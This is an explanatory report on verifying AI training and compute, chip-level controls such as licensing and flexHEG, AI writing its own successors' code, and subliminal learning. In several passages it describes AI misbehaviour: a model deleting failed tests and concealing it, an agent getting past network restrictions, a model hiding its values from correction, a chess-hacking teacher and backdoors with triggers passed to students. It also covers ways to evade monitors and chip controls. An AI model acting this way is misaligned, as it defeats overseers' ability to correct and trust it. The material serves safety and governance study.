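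*Proof-of-Learning*, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021, dealt with this by repeating the segments in which the weights had moved furthest. They argued that forging a convincing record would take at least as much work as honest training. Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less, partly because a forger who knows this rule can spread a change over many small movements. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud suggested another check, based on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. A checkpoint therefore contains some evidence of the data that came immediately before it. These checks catch some cheating, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still list detecting code and data designed to evade partial repetition as an unsolved problem.

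Rounding causes a more basic difficulty because it makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. Different chip models often split a long sum differently to suit their number of circuits, and the software library may change the split when the amount of work changes.

The auditor could allow a small difference between the checkpoints. To be sure of never accusing an honest laboratory, the auditor would have to allow for the worst possible rounding error. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the worst-case error grows roughly with $n$, while the usual error grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. With 4,096 numbers, the allowed difference would be about 64 times the usual error. An attacker could hide changes within that allowance, and the compiler experiments showed that even tiny changes can matter.

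Exact repetition would avoid this, and it already works in some conditions, as it did on the healthy servers in Ma and colleagues' study. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got identical training results on three different types of Nvidia GPU. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases so that the auditor can round them the same way. The extra digits slow training, and their largest model had 117 million weights, far fewer than Wren has.

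Most progress in 2025 was in running finished models. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should have made every answer the same, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the number of requests the server handled at once varied, which changed how it divided up the sums. After they rewrote the calculations to keep the division fixed, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. A training run slowed by the same proportion would need about 60% more accelerator time, which would cost Fenwick far more than the audit.

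An exact match would show that Fenwick's recorded code and data produced that part of the training, though not that the data was clean.

### Checks between parties who distrust each other

An auditor who repeats Wren's training has to load Wren's weights and data, and could steal them. Fenwick might accept that risk with a reputable firm, but two governments that want to check each other's AI projects probably would not. Most of the detailed work on this problem concerns agreements between states.

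Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose repeating declared work in a data centre that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what goes into it. The inspecting country would learn whether the results matched without getting a copy of the model. They call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

They combine it with compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check how much of the available chip time it covers. For example, 10,000 accelerators provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few to hide a training run that needs 3 million. But they could be more than enough to train a finished model further, and experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a small amount of further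 training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Compute accounting is therefore better at detecting large secret projects than at detecting tampering with a particular model.

Baker and colleagues compare six ways to verify such agreements. The first uses features built into AI chips, such as attestation. Two use separate devices: taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work.

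Features built into the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, because they are closest to the calculation. But one government would have to trust chips that the other side may have designed, made or held for years, and Baker and colleagues describe the security problems as severe. Separate devices can work with chips that nobody trusts, and engineers can put security ahead of speed in their design. Some could go into existing data centres, though the strongest taps would require new hardware around the chips. A tap captures only the traffic between accelerators, so inspectors have to work out whether it fits the declared work.

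Baker and colleagues think that each of the six could provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They expect that the methods based on chips and devices could still be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. Their study is a working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

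Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar design in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Data centres would install narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a data centre that both sides had verified would analyse the results privately. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast is informed, but nobody has yet tested such a system against a state that wanted to cheat.

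Both countries need to verify the device. The inspecting country worries that it will report whatever its owner wants, while the country that owns the data centre worries that it will leak that country's secrets. Both can read the device's code, build it separately and compare the hashes. For the hardware, they could agree on an open design and order a batch of identical devices. Each side would then choose some at random to take apart, and they would install others from the same batch. Baker and colleagues say this process still lacks a reliable way to check that a scanned chip matches its engineers' design.

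### Who checks the checkers

An auditor's accelerators could contain the same Trojan as Fenwick's. The auditor could have a laboratory inspect them, but the laboratory's microscope contains a computer whose maker must also be trusted. Adding more checkers of the same kind never solves this problem. Checkers help much more if they are simpler than the thing they check, older than the attack, or unlikely to fail in the same way.

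Checking a result often takes much less work than producing it. Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If a chip claims that $AB=C$, a checker can pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that each test catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so 20 tests miss one less than once in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual method of repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the 20 tests take about one billion. An ordinary computer can do that quickly. (With rounded numbers, the checker also has to allow a small difference, which weakens the test.)

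A small machine can also settle a dispute between two large ones. In Verde, a 2025 scheme from researchers at the company Gensyn and their collaborators, a customer gives the same training job to at least two providers. If the results differ, a referee looks for the first step where the providers disagree. It compares their hashes at the midpoint of the run, then repeats the comparison on the half that contains the first disagreement, until it has found the step. For 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough. The referee then finds the first calculation that differs within that step and repeats only that one. The customer gets the right result as long as one provider is honest, but pays for the training at least twice. The method also works only if the same calculation gives exactly the same result on every provider's machines.

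An older chip is easier to trust because an attacker can't easily plan for a use that nobody has thought of yet. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a device that confirms an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing secret details. They based it on the 6502, a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. Anyone is very unlikely to have hidden a circuit in a 1970s processor to cheat a warhead inspection decades later, and the chip is simple enough for people to examine completely. A similar machine could compare hashes for Fenwick or protect its list of approved checkpoints, but it would be far too slow to repeat even one step of Wren's training.

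Independent suppliers help, as Wheeler's second compiler did, because an attacker has to corrupt all of them in compatible ways. Suppose each of three checkers has a 10% chance of being compromised. If the chances are independent, all three are compromised only 0.1% of the time. But if all three came from one factory, and there were a 5% chance that someone had tampered with everything it made, the chance that all of them are compromised would be at least 5%, however many checkers Fenwick bought there. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals, so two accelerators from different companies may be less independent than they look.

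## Controls built into the chips

Suppose Fenwick's chips, tools and data pass every check, and Wren still learns to delete failed tests and hide that it did so. Fenwick can then only stop Wren, and it can't stop a stolen copy. Some researchers therefore want to put controls in the accelerators themselves, so that people could limit what a model does wherever it runs. Lawmakers in Washington want some of the same controls to keep American chips out of China.

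There are four main kinds of control, and many designs combine several of them:

| Control | What the chip does | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Helps someone check roughly where it is | What it is running |
| Licensing | Runs only with a current, signed permission | Whether the owner keeps the promises behind the licence |
| Caps and shutdown | Limits the size of a job, or stops working | Harm from small jobs, or on chips without the control |
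| Rule checking | Blocks any job that breaks a stated rule | Harm that the rule doesn't describe |

To check a chip's location, a computer in a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the computer. Slow networks and deliberate delays only make a chip look further away, so the test can show that a chip is near the computer but not that it is far away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result is usually precise only to the level of a country. The test also locates the chip's signing key rather than the chip itself.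 Someone who extracted the key, as researchers did with Intel's attestation keys in 2025, could leave it on another machine in the permitted country and move the chip elsewhere.

A remote off switch sounds simpler, but the chip's owner decides which messages reach it and can block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of off switch. The authority stops a chip by not renewing its licence, and the owner has no message to block. (The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back.)

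How quickly an authority can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence depends on how long each licence lasts. If a licence lasts 90 days and the authority decides on day 10 to stop the chip, the chip can run for another 80 days. Hourly licences would let the authority stop it within an hour, but a two-hour outage at the authority would then halt every chip that depended on it. A 90-day licence would be too slow to stop an agent like the one that got past OpenAI's network restrictions, though it could still limit what someone does with a stolen accelerator.

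### Hardware that runs only proven code

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the strictest version of rule checking in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Their "provably compliant hardware" would run a program only if the program came with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Such programs are called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis.

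Suppose a program must never read outside a list of ten numbers, whose positions run from 0 to 9. The program starts a counter at 0, adds 1 each time it repeats, and reads the number at the counter's position only while the counter is below 10. The proof is that the counter starts at 0 and only grows, so it is never negative, and the program reads only when the counter is at most 9. If someone changed "below 10" to "at most 10", the proof would fail and the hardware wouldn't run the program.

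Their argument for controlling AI this way has roughly six premises:

1. Powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness in the systems around them, and training a model to behave well doesn't remove every weakness.
2. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove something false or do something impossible.
3. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker.
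4. People can describe the safety they want, and the systems involved, precisely enough to prove things about them.
5. If a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
6. Manufacturers can build hardware that enforces the proofs, and governments can require all sufficiently powerful hardware to work this way.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that this is the only path that guarantees control of a very capable AI.

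The strongest part of the argument is that proofs are easy to check. One cited proof checker has about 300 lines of Python, which a person could read in an afternoon. AI has also become better at finding proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate for automatically verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI models had to write verified programs themselves, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language made for such proofs, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Proving things about a whole data centre would be much harder than solving test problems like these.

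The claim about missing proofs is true only in a narrow sense. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a fully described computer can never reach a dangerous state, a list of every state it can reach would prove that. But a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the visible universe has atoms, so the proof might be too long for anyone to find. A proof could also be missing only because the description of the computer is incomplete.

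Wren couldn't run on this hardware as a file of weights. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily, so they would use neural networks to discover knowledge and then have AI rewrite it as ordinary code. They argue that the code needn't be slower, because neural networks are better at learning, not at running what they have learned. Nobody has done this for a modern language model. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need to be about as capable as a person, and some researchers think that would be too late. They also suggest having a second AI take the first one's network apart.

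### What a proof can cover

Most of the criticism concerns whether a proof about a description of a system holds for the physical system. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The rover's engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make the landing software fail. This did not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

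Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats. In 2022 a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. To predict from physics how a new virus would affect a person, researchers might have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years, after somehow measuring its starting condition. Dickson expects AI to help people find proofs, but doubts it will help much with these models until it is well beyond human ability.

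His last objection applies directly to chips. A buyer can check a proof about a machine's design, but the proof doesn't show that the machine in front of them has that design. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit, so the buyer would still need intensive physical inspections.

In comments under Dickson's post, Omohundro defends a more modest proposal. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, could require a signature from a committee that had approved the sequence, so the machine would not have to predict what the sequence does to the human body. The proof would only have to show that the machine can't work without the signature. Engineers would also design new systems to be easy to verify, because proving things about existing systems is much harder. Other commenters objected that Dickson had treated a broader framework as if it made the same demands. *Towards Guaranteed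 Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, allows for guarantees that only limit the probability of harm. Dickson replied that when an adversary is looking for the exception, such a guarantee isn't of much interest unless the probability is close to zero.

The modest proposal is more believable, but it achieves less. If a chip checks only for a signature, safety depends on the judgement of whoever signs. Even if a chip provably ran only models that a committee had approved, the committee would still have to find out whether Wren follows Fenwick's page of aims.

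Omohundro himself cited Rowhammer, the bit-flipping attack on memory, as an attack that works below the level digital proofs describe. He wants to extend the formal model to cover the hardware's electrical behavior and have AI rewrite programs so that they never cause the harmful patterns. Chip designers are far from being able to do this. Another commenter noted that designers formally verify only small parts of a chip. In one 2023 project, the proof for a single operation, double-precision division, took 7.5 hours of computing, though it only has to be done once.

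Yudkowsky doesn't ask for such a proof either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, explains that a proof about an AI's real-world behaviour could fail because people might be wrong about how the world works. Verified software can still be worth having. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly favours verified software, but not as a substitute for working on the safety of AI systems themselves.

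### Flexible guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose something less strict, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Dalrymple had the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the study. A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an accelerator. The guarantee processor is a small computer that can read the data and instructions passing between the accelerator and everything else. The enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor.

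The guarantee processor could keep records. Suppose three accelerators do two, three and four units of work on Wren, and each one's guarantee processor signs a receipt. Another guarantee processor could add up the receipts and sign a statement that Wren took fewer than ten units, which is all an inspector would learn. The guarantee processor could also block a training run that exceeded a limit, or encrypt Wren's weights so that only approved accelerators could use them. Encryption would help against theft, because a stolen file would be useless on ordinary chips.

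How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. For records of past work, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think inspectors only need to be able to tell whether someone has opened it. Limits on future work require a stronger enclosure, because the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator. The enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker got through.

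Enclosures that respond to tampering often depend on a battery to keep working when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests avoiding the battery by calculating the chip's secret key from physical measurements of the enclosure. If someone cut the enclosure open, the measurements would change and the chip could no longer recreate the key.

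An enclosure that can destroy an accelerator may do so by mistake. If 0.1% of 100,000 accelerators had a false alarm each year, their owner would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that attackers could also trigger the response to disable machines.

People will need to change the rules as AI changes. A guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the approvers named in advance had signed it. The required signatures could range from the chip owner's to those of a large majority of the countries in a treaty, and could differ by the kind of update. The processor could also block the accelerator unless the owner installed an update every three months or so, which would stop owners from keeping old rules by staying offline. Because an update could change who approves later updates, the first group of approvers would have a great deal of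 power.

Dalrymple originally wanted to limit that power by making some updates impossible, such as one that forced chips to report on their owners. He also wanted the chips to enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible for early versions. A chip can't detect its user's intentions, so it can't tell whether someone searching for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. To rule out harmful updates, engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" exactly, in software that nobody could correct later.

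Most of the system doesn't exist yet. Petrie and Aarne want it ready for large data centres by 2027, but by their own estimates that is unrealistic for controls that manufacturers build into new chips. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, the controls would be ready in late 2028 at the earliest. Replacing an existing part, such as the network card, would be quicker, but an attacker might find the replacement easier to detach.

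Engineers still have to build a guarantee processor that outsiders can examine, and an enclosure that resists a government's attack without trapping too much heat. They also need reliable ways to add up work across thousands of accelerators. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, a researcher who co-wrote the flexHEG study proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The programme would aim for a mature prototype and leave full production to industry.

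### Is such a control a backdoor?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with lower performance to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 could do either.

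Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He did not object to software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use it.

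Reber's historical example was the Clipper encryption chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The government planned to keep copies of the chips' keys so that it could, with legal permission, listen to conversations. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could prevent this by forging a 16-bit check value, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The project soon failed.

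Supporters of hardware controls answer that backdoors are hidden, whereas anyone could examine the controls they propose. IFP's essay argues that "building securely means building openly", and Petrie and Aarne's design goals rule out secret surveillance, secret control and deliberate security flaws. The supporters are right that a licensing system everyone knows about is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

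But an open design answers only part of Reber's objection. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips match the published design, which they can't yet do reliably for a modern accelerator. Owners may also have good reasons to reject a kill switch they know about. If a Chinese company's accelerators needed permission from Washington every month, publishing the licensing software would not make the company less dependent on Washington.

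Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only verifies claims and can't stop the chip. This avoids most of the objection to kill switches, but it gives up the ability to halt a system with the wrong goals.

### If someone steals or abuses the key

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key does. Someone with a licensing key could issue licences for smuggled accelerators, and nothing would visibly stop working. The licensing authority would then have to replace the key on every chip that relied on it, and might have to stop any chips whose key it couldn't replace.

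A key that can approve updates on its own is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to replace the guarantee processor's software. The processor can read whatever enters or leaves the accelerator, so the thief might then copy Wren's weights, alter the training data on its way in, or shut down every accelerator that accepted the update. Fenwick could lose the control of Wren that it would have added the processor to protect.

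Requiring several signatures reduces this risk. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of losing their key to a thief and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an urgent repair:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can approve an update | Chance that an urgent repair fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys is better than relying on a single key in both respects. Requiring all five almost eliminates the risk of theft, but any one keyholder can then block a repair. As with Fenwick's checkers, these figures hold only if the keyholders are independent. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, which would make a small group of keyholders an obvious target.

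Even a legitimate keyholder can do harm. A government could refuse licences to a company that criticised it, or to every hospital in a rival country. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, which would make it harder for one of them to use the rules against the others. They also suggest that a chip should always allow a baseline of uses, such as work on small clusters, even after its licence expired. But if the baseline turned out to have a loophole, nobody could reliably make owners install a correction.

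### Law and practice in December 2026

So far, lawmakers and companies have concentrated on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The Senate has included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House in January, wants to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final version. The two chambers are still negotiating that version, and the Trump administration has not endorsed the measure, so chipmakers are not yet legally required to track their chips.

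On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a data centre has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the information will support audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

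When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. The new requirement removes that choice for some of them but, as CBS News describes the announcement, doesn't give Nvidia a way to shut chips down. Nvidia can therefore still say it has no kill switch, but Reber's comparison with the owner of a lost phone no longer fits customers who must use the software.

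If Fenwick's operator had to use the software, Fenwick would have better evidence that its accelerators were in the right building, but not that they were unaltered. A chip with a Trojan added at the factory would still report its location correctly. Fenwick also could not tell from the location what Wren had learned, since Fenwick's founder could give Wren a secret loyalty on accelerators that had never left the building.

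Petrie and colleagues think a working flexHEG might eventually verify that a developer had trained a model in a particular way to follow a published specification. They caution that verifying a model's goals would be harder, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals.

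## When AI writes the code and helps design the chips

Until now people have done nearly all the work on Wren, but Fenwick wants Wren to help build Wren 2. Suppose Wren writes most of the training code, supplies the sample answers and scores the exercises. Fenwick's staff would still make Wren 2's starting state in the sense that they decided to accept Wren's work, but if they can't judge that work, accepting it gives them little say over what Wren 2 becomes.

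How far real laboratories have gone down this road depends on what one counts. It helps to separate four thresholds:

| Threshold | Crossed by late 2026? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code that people review | Yes | Set the task, then read and approve the result |
| AI writes code that nobody reads closely | Probably, for some code | Look at samples and at what automatic reviewers flag |
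| AI shapes its successors' training | Partly | Choose the goals and decide which results to trust |
| AI designs the hardware | Only for parts of a chip | Set the requirements and approve the whole design |

### Who writes the code, and who reads it

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when including scripts and experiments. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code.

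The companies report these figures about themselves. For comparison, a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Fortune, 2026). The share of lines that AI writes is also a poor measure of its influence, because one line in Wren 2's scoring rule could matter more than ten thousand lines of routine code.

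It is harder to tell how closely people read what they approve. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent the same hours reading would have an eighth as much time for each line. The company says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That helps against honest mistakes, but it means Claude is reviewing code that Claude wrote.

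People see even less of what agents do while they work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automatic monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

### Who shapes the next model

Raj also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

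Some of this work changes how models train. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Claude agents designed every experiment in a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

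OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up very little of what the agents produced. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up a system, pause it or release it.

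Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that laboratories have no standard method of measurement and may use AI to rate AI's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, and argued that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it automated all the research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic now plans to let outside evaluators work inside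 the company with access comparable to its employees'.

### AI in chip design and chip checking

AI has helped design production chips for several years, but only parts of them. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its TPU accelerators. Other researchers have disputed how much better AlphaChip's layouts are than those from ordinary design software, but not that Google used them.

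A later Google system, AlphaEvolve, comes closer to a model working on its own successors. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests decide which changes to keep. In 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and that engineers had put the simpler circuit into a forthcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also sped up by 23% one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

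Neither change gave AI much freedom. Engineers can check that a simplified circuit gives the same outputs as the old one, so it would be hard to hide anything extra in it. A design that an AI system had written from scratch would be much harder to check, because there would be no older circuit to compare it with.

AI can also help look for flaws. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses an accelerator design published by Nvidia as its example. The researchers focused on the block that receives requests to change the accelerator's settings. An automated workflow built on language models listed what needed protection, described a likely threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, 30 of the 31 test requests reached other parts of the accelerator without any check that the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address.

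Hasan and colleagues don't claim that chips based on this design are vulnerable, because other circuits may check permissions before a request arrives. They also insist that engineers test whatever the AI produces with simulation and formal proof. This makes the finding believable, because anyone can rerun the simulation without trusting the model that suggested it. Simulation gives less protection against omissions. A model with a secret loyalty could leave one circuit off the list of those to protect, and every test it wrote would still give an accurate result.

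### Thompson's argument, applied to models

Thompson's tampered compiler survived because each version compiled the next. Some writers extend his argument to AI systems that help train their successors. Suppose Fenwick asks Wren what it values, gets an alarming answer, and trains Wren until the answers improve. Wren's values may have changed, or Wren may only have learned which answers Fenwick likes. In the second case, when Wren helps build Wren 2, it could pass on both its old values and the habit of hiding them. Fenwick could verify every correction it had made and still not know which had happened. These writers conclude that people could never fully trust a correction to such a series of models.

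The analogy holds fairly well for checking. Reading the training code and data doesn't reveal what Wren 2 will do, just as reading the source code didn't reveal what Thompson's compiler would do. In both cases, people may be inspecting a system with tools it produced. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* adds that weights work like a program nobody wrote, so Thompson's warning applies even without an attacker. The post also notes one advantage for defenders. A model can't yet hide its weights from someone who inspects them, whereas Thompson's compiler could tamper with the program that would have exposed it. Fenwick would lose some of that advantage if Wren wrote the inspection software.

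Training makes a deliberate handover more difficult than compiling does. Thompson's change copied itself exactly, because a compiler translates every line of its successor. Wren would influence only part of what goes into Wren 2, and would have to predict how training would use that part. Even OpenAI's engineers got such a prediction wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Another objection is that an AI system would have no reason to touch the low-level software beneath a neural network, because most changes there would break it. Google's use of AlphaEvolve to improve that kind of software weakens this objection. In tests, AI agents have also tampered with software supply chains. A more hopeful reply is that a capable AI system would know about Thompson's attack, search for hidden changes and rebuild itself from scratch to remove them. That would help Fenwick only if that system already had the goals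 Fenwick wanted.

These difficulties are less reassuring because experiments suggest that a model can pass on a trait without planning to.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The owl experiment comes from *Subliminal Learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls, and trained another, the student, on the teacher's numbers. A filter first discarded every answer from the teacher that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. This removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud, Le and colleagues kept 10,000 of the rest.

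The student was never given the instruction about owls. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time after training, compared with 12% before. Training on numbers from an ordinary teacher did not have this effect.

Teachers also passed on more harmful traits. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Although the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models. In other experiments, the teacher passed on its trait through computer code or written reasoning.

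A toy model with a single weight, $w$, shows how this can happen. It outputs $2w$ when asked for a number and $3w$ when asked how much it likes owls. The weight starts at 1. Training the teacher to give a higher owl rating moves its weight to 1.1, which also changes its number from 2 to 2.2. A student that starts at 1 and learns to output 2.2 will also end with a weight of 1.1, so its owl rating rises from 3 to 3.3. No filter could catch this, because nothing about the number 2.2 suggests owls.

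With many weights, the student may not copy the teacher exactly, but it still tends to move the same way. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be a table showing how much each output on the student's training data changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about $J\Delta$. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

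$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. The original paper proves a related result. Both arguments cover only a small step from a shared starting point, while real training takes many steps.

The shared starting point matters because a model with a different one may use its weights differently. In a second toy model, the weight that sets the number might have nothing to do with owls. The original experiments mostly found no transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Wren 2 would be at greatest risk if Fenwick built it from the same pretrained weights as Wren, which is also the cheapest approach.

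### How far the effect goes

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computing resources by training a smaller set of added values instead of the original weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added values and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the general instructions given to the student differed between training and testing.

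Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training changed all the weights. They also found some between models that had different starting weights, or even different designs. Most of their experiments used models with only 160 million weights. They counted the runs in which a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did:

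| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the design (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that don't share a base model, but sharing one makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for any of three animals between OLMo and Qwen models. Ordinary writing may carry traits between different models better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text, which could hold subtler clues to meaning than a list of numbers.

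In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same channel to transmit traits more complicated than a harmless liking for owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so it had learned part of the backdoor, including its trigger. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by hacking the game. Its student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

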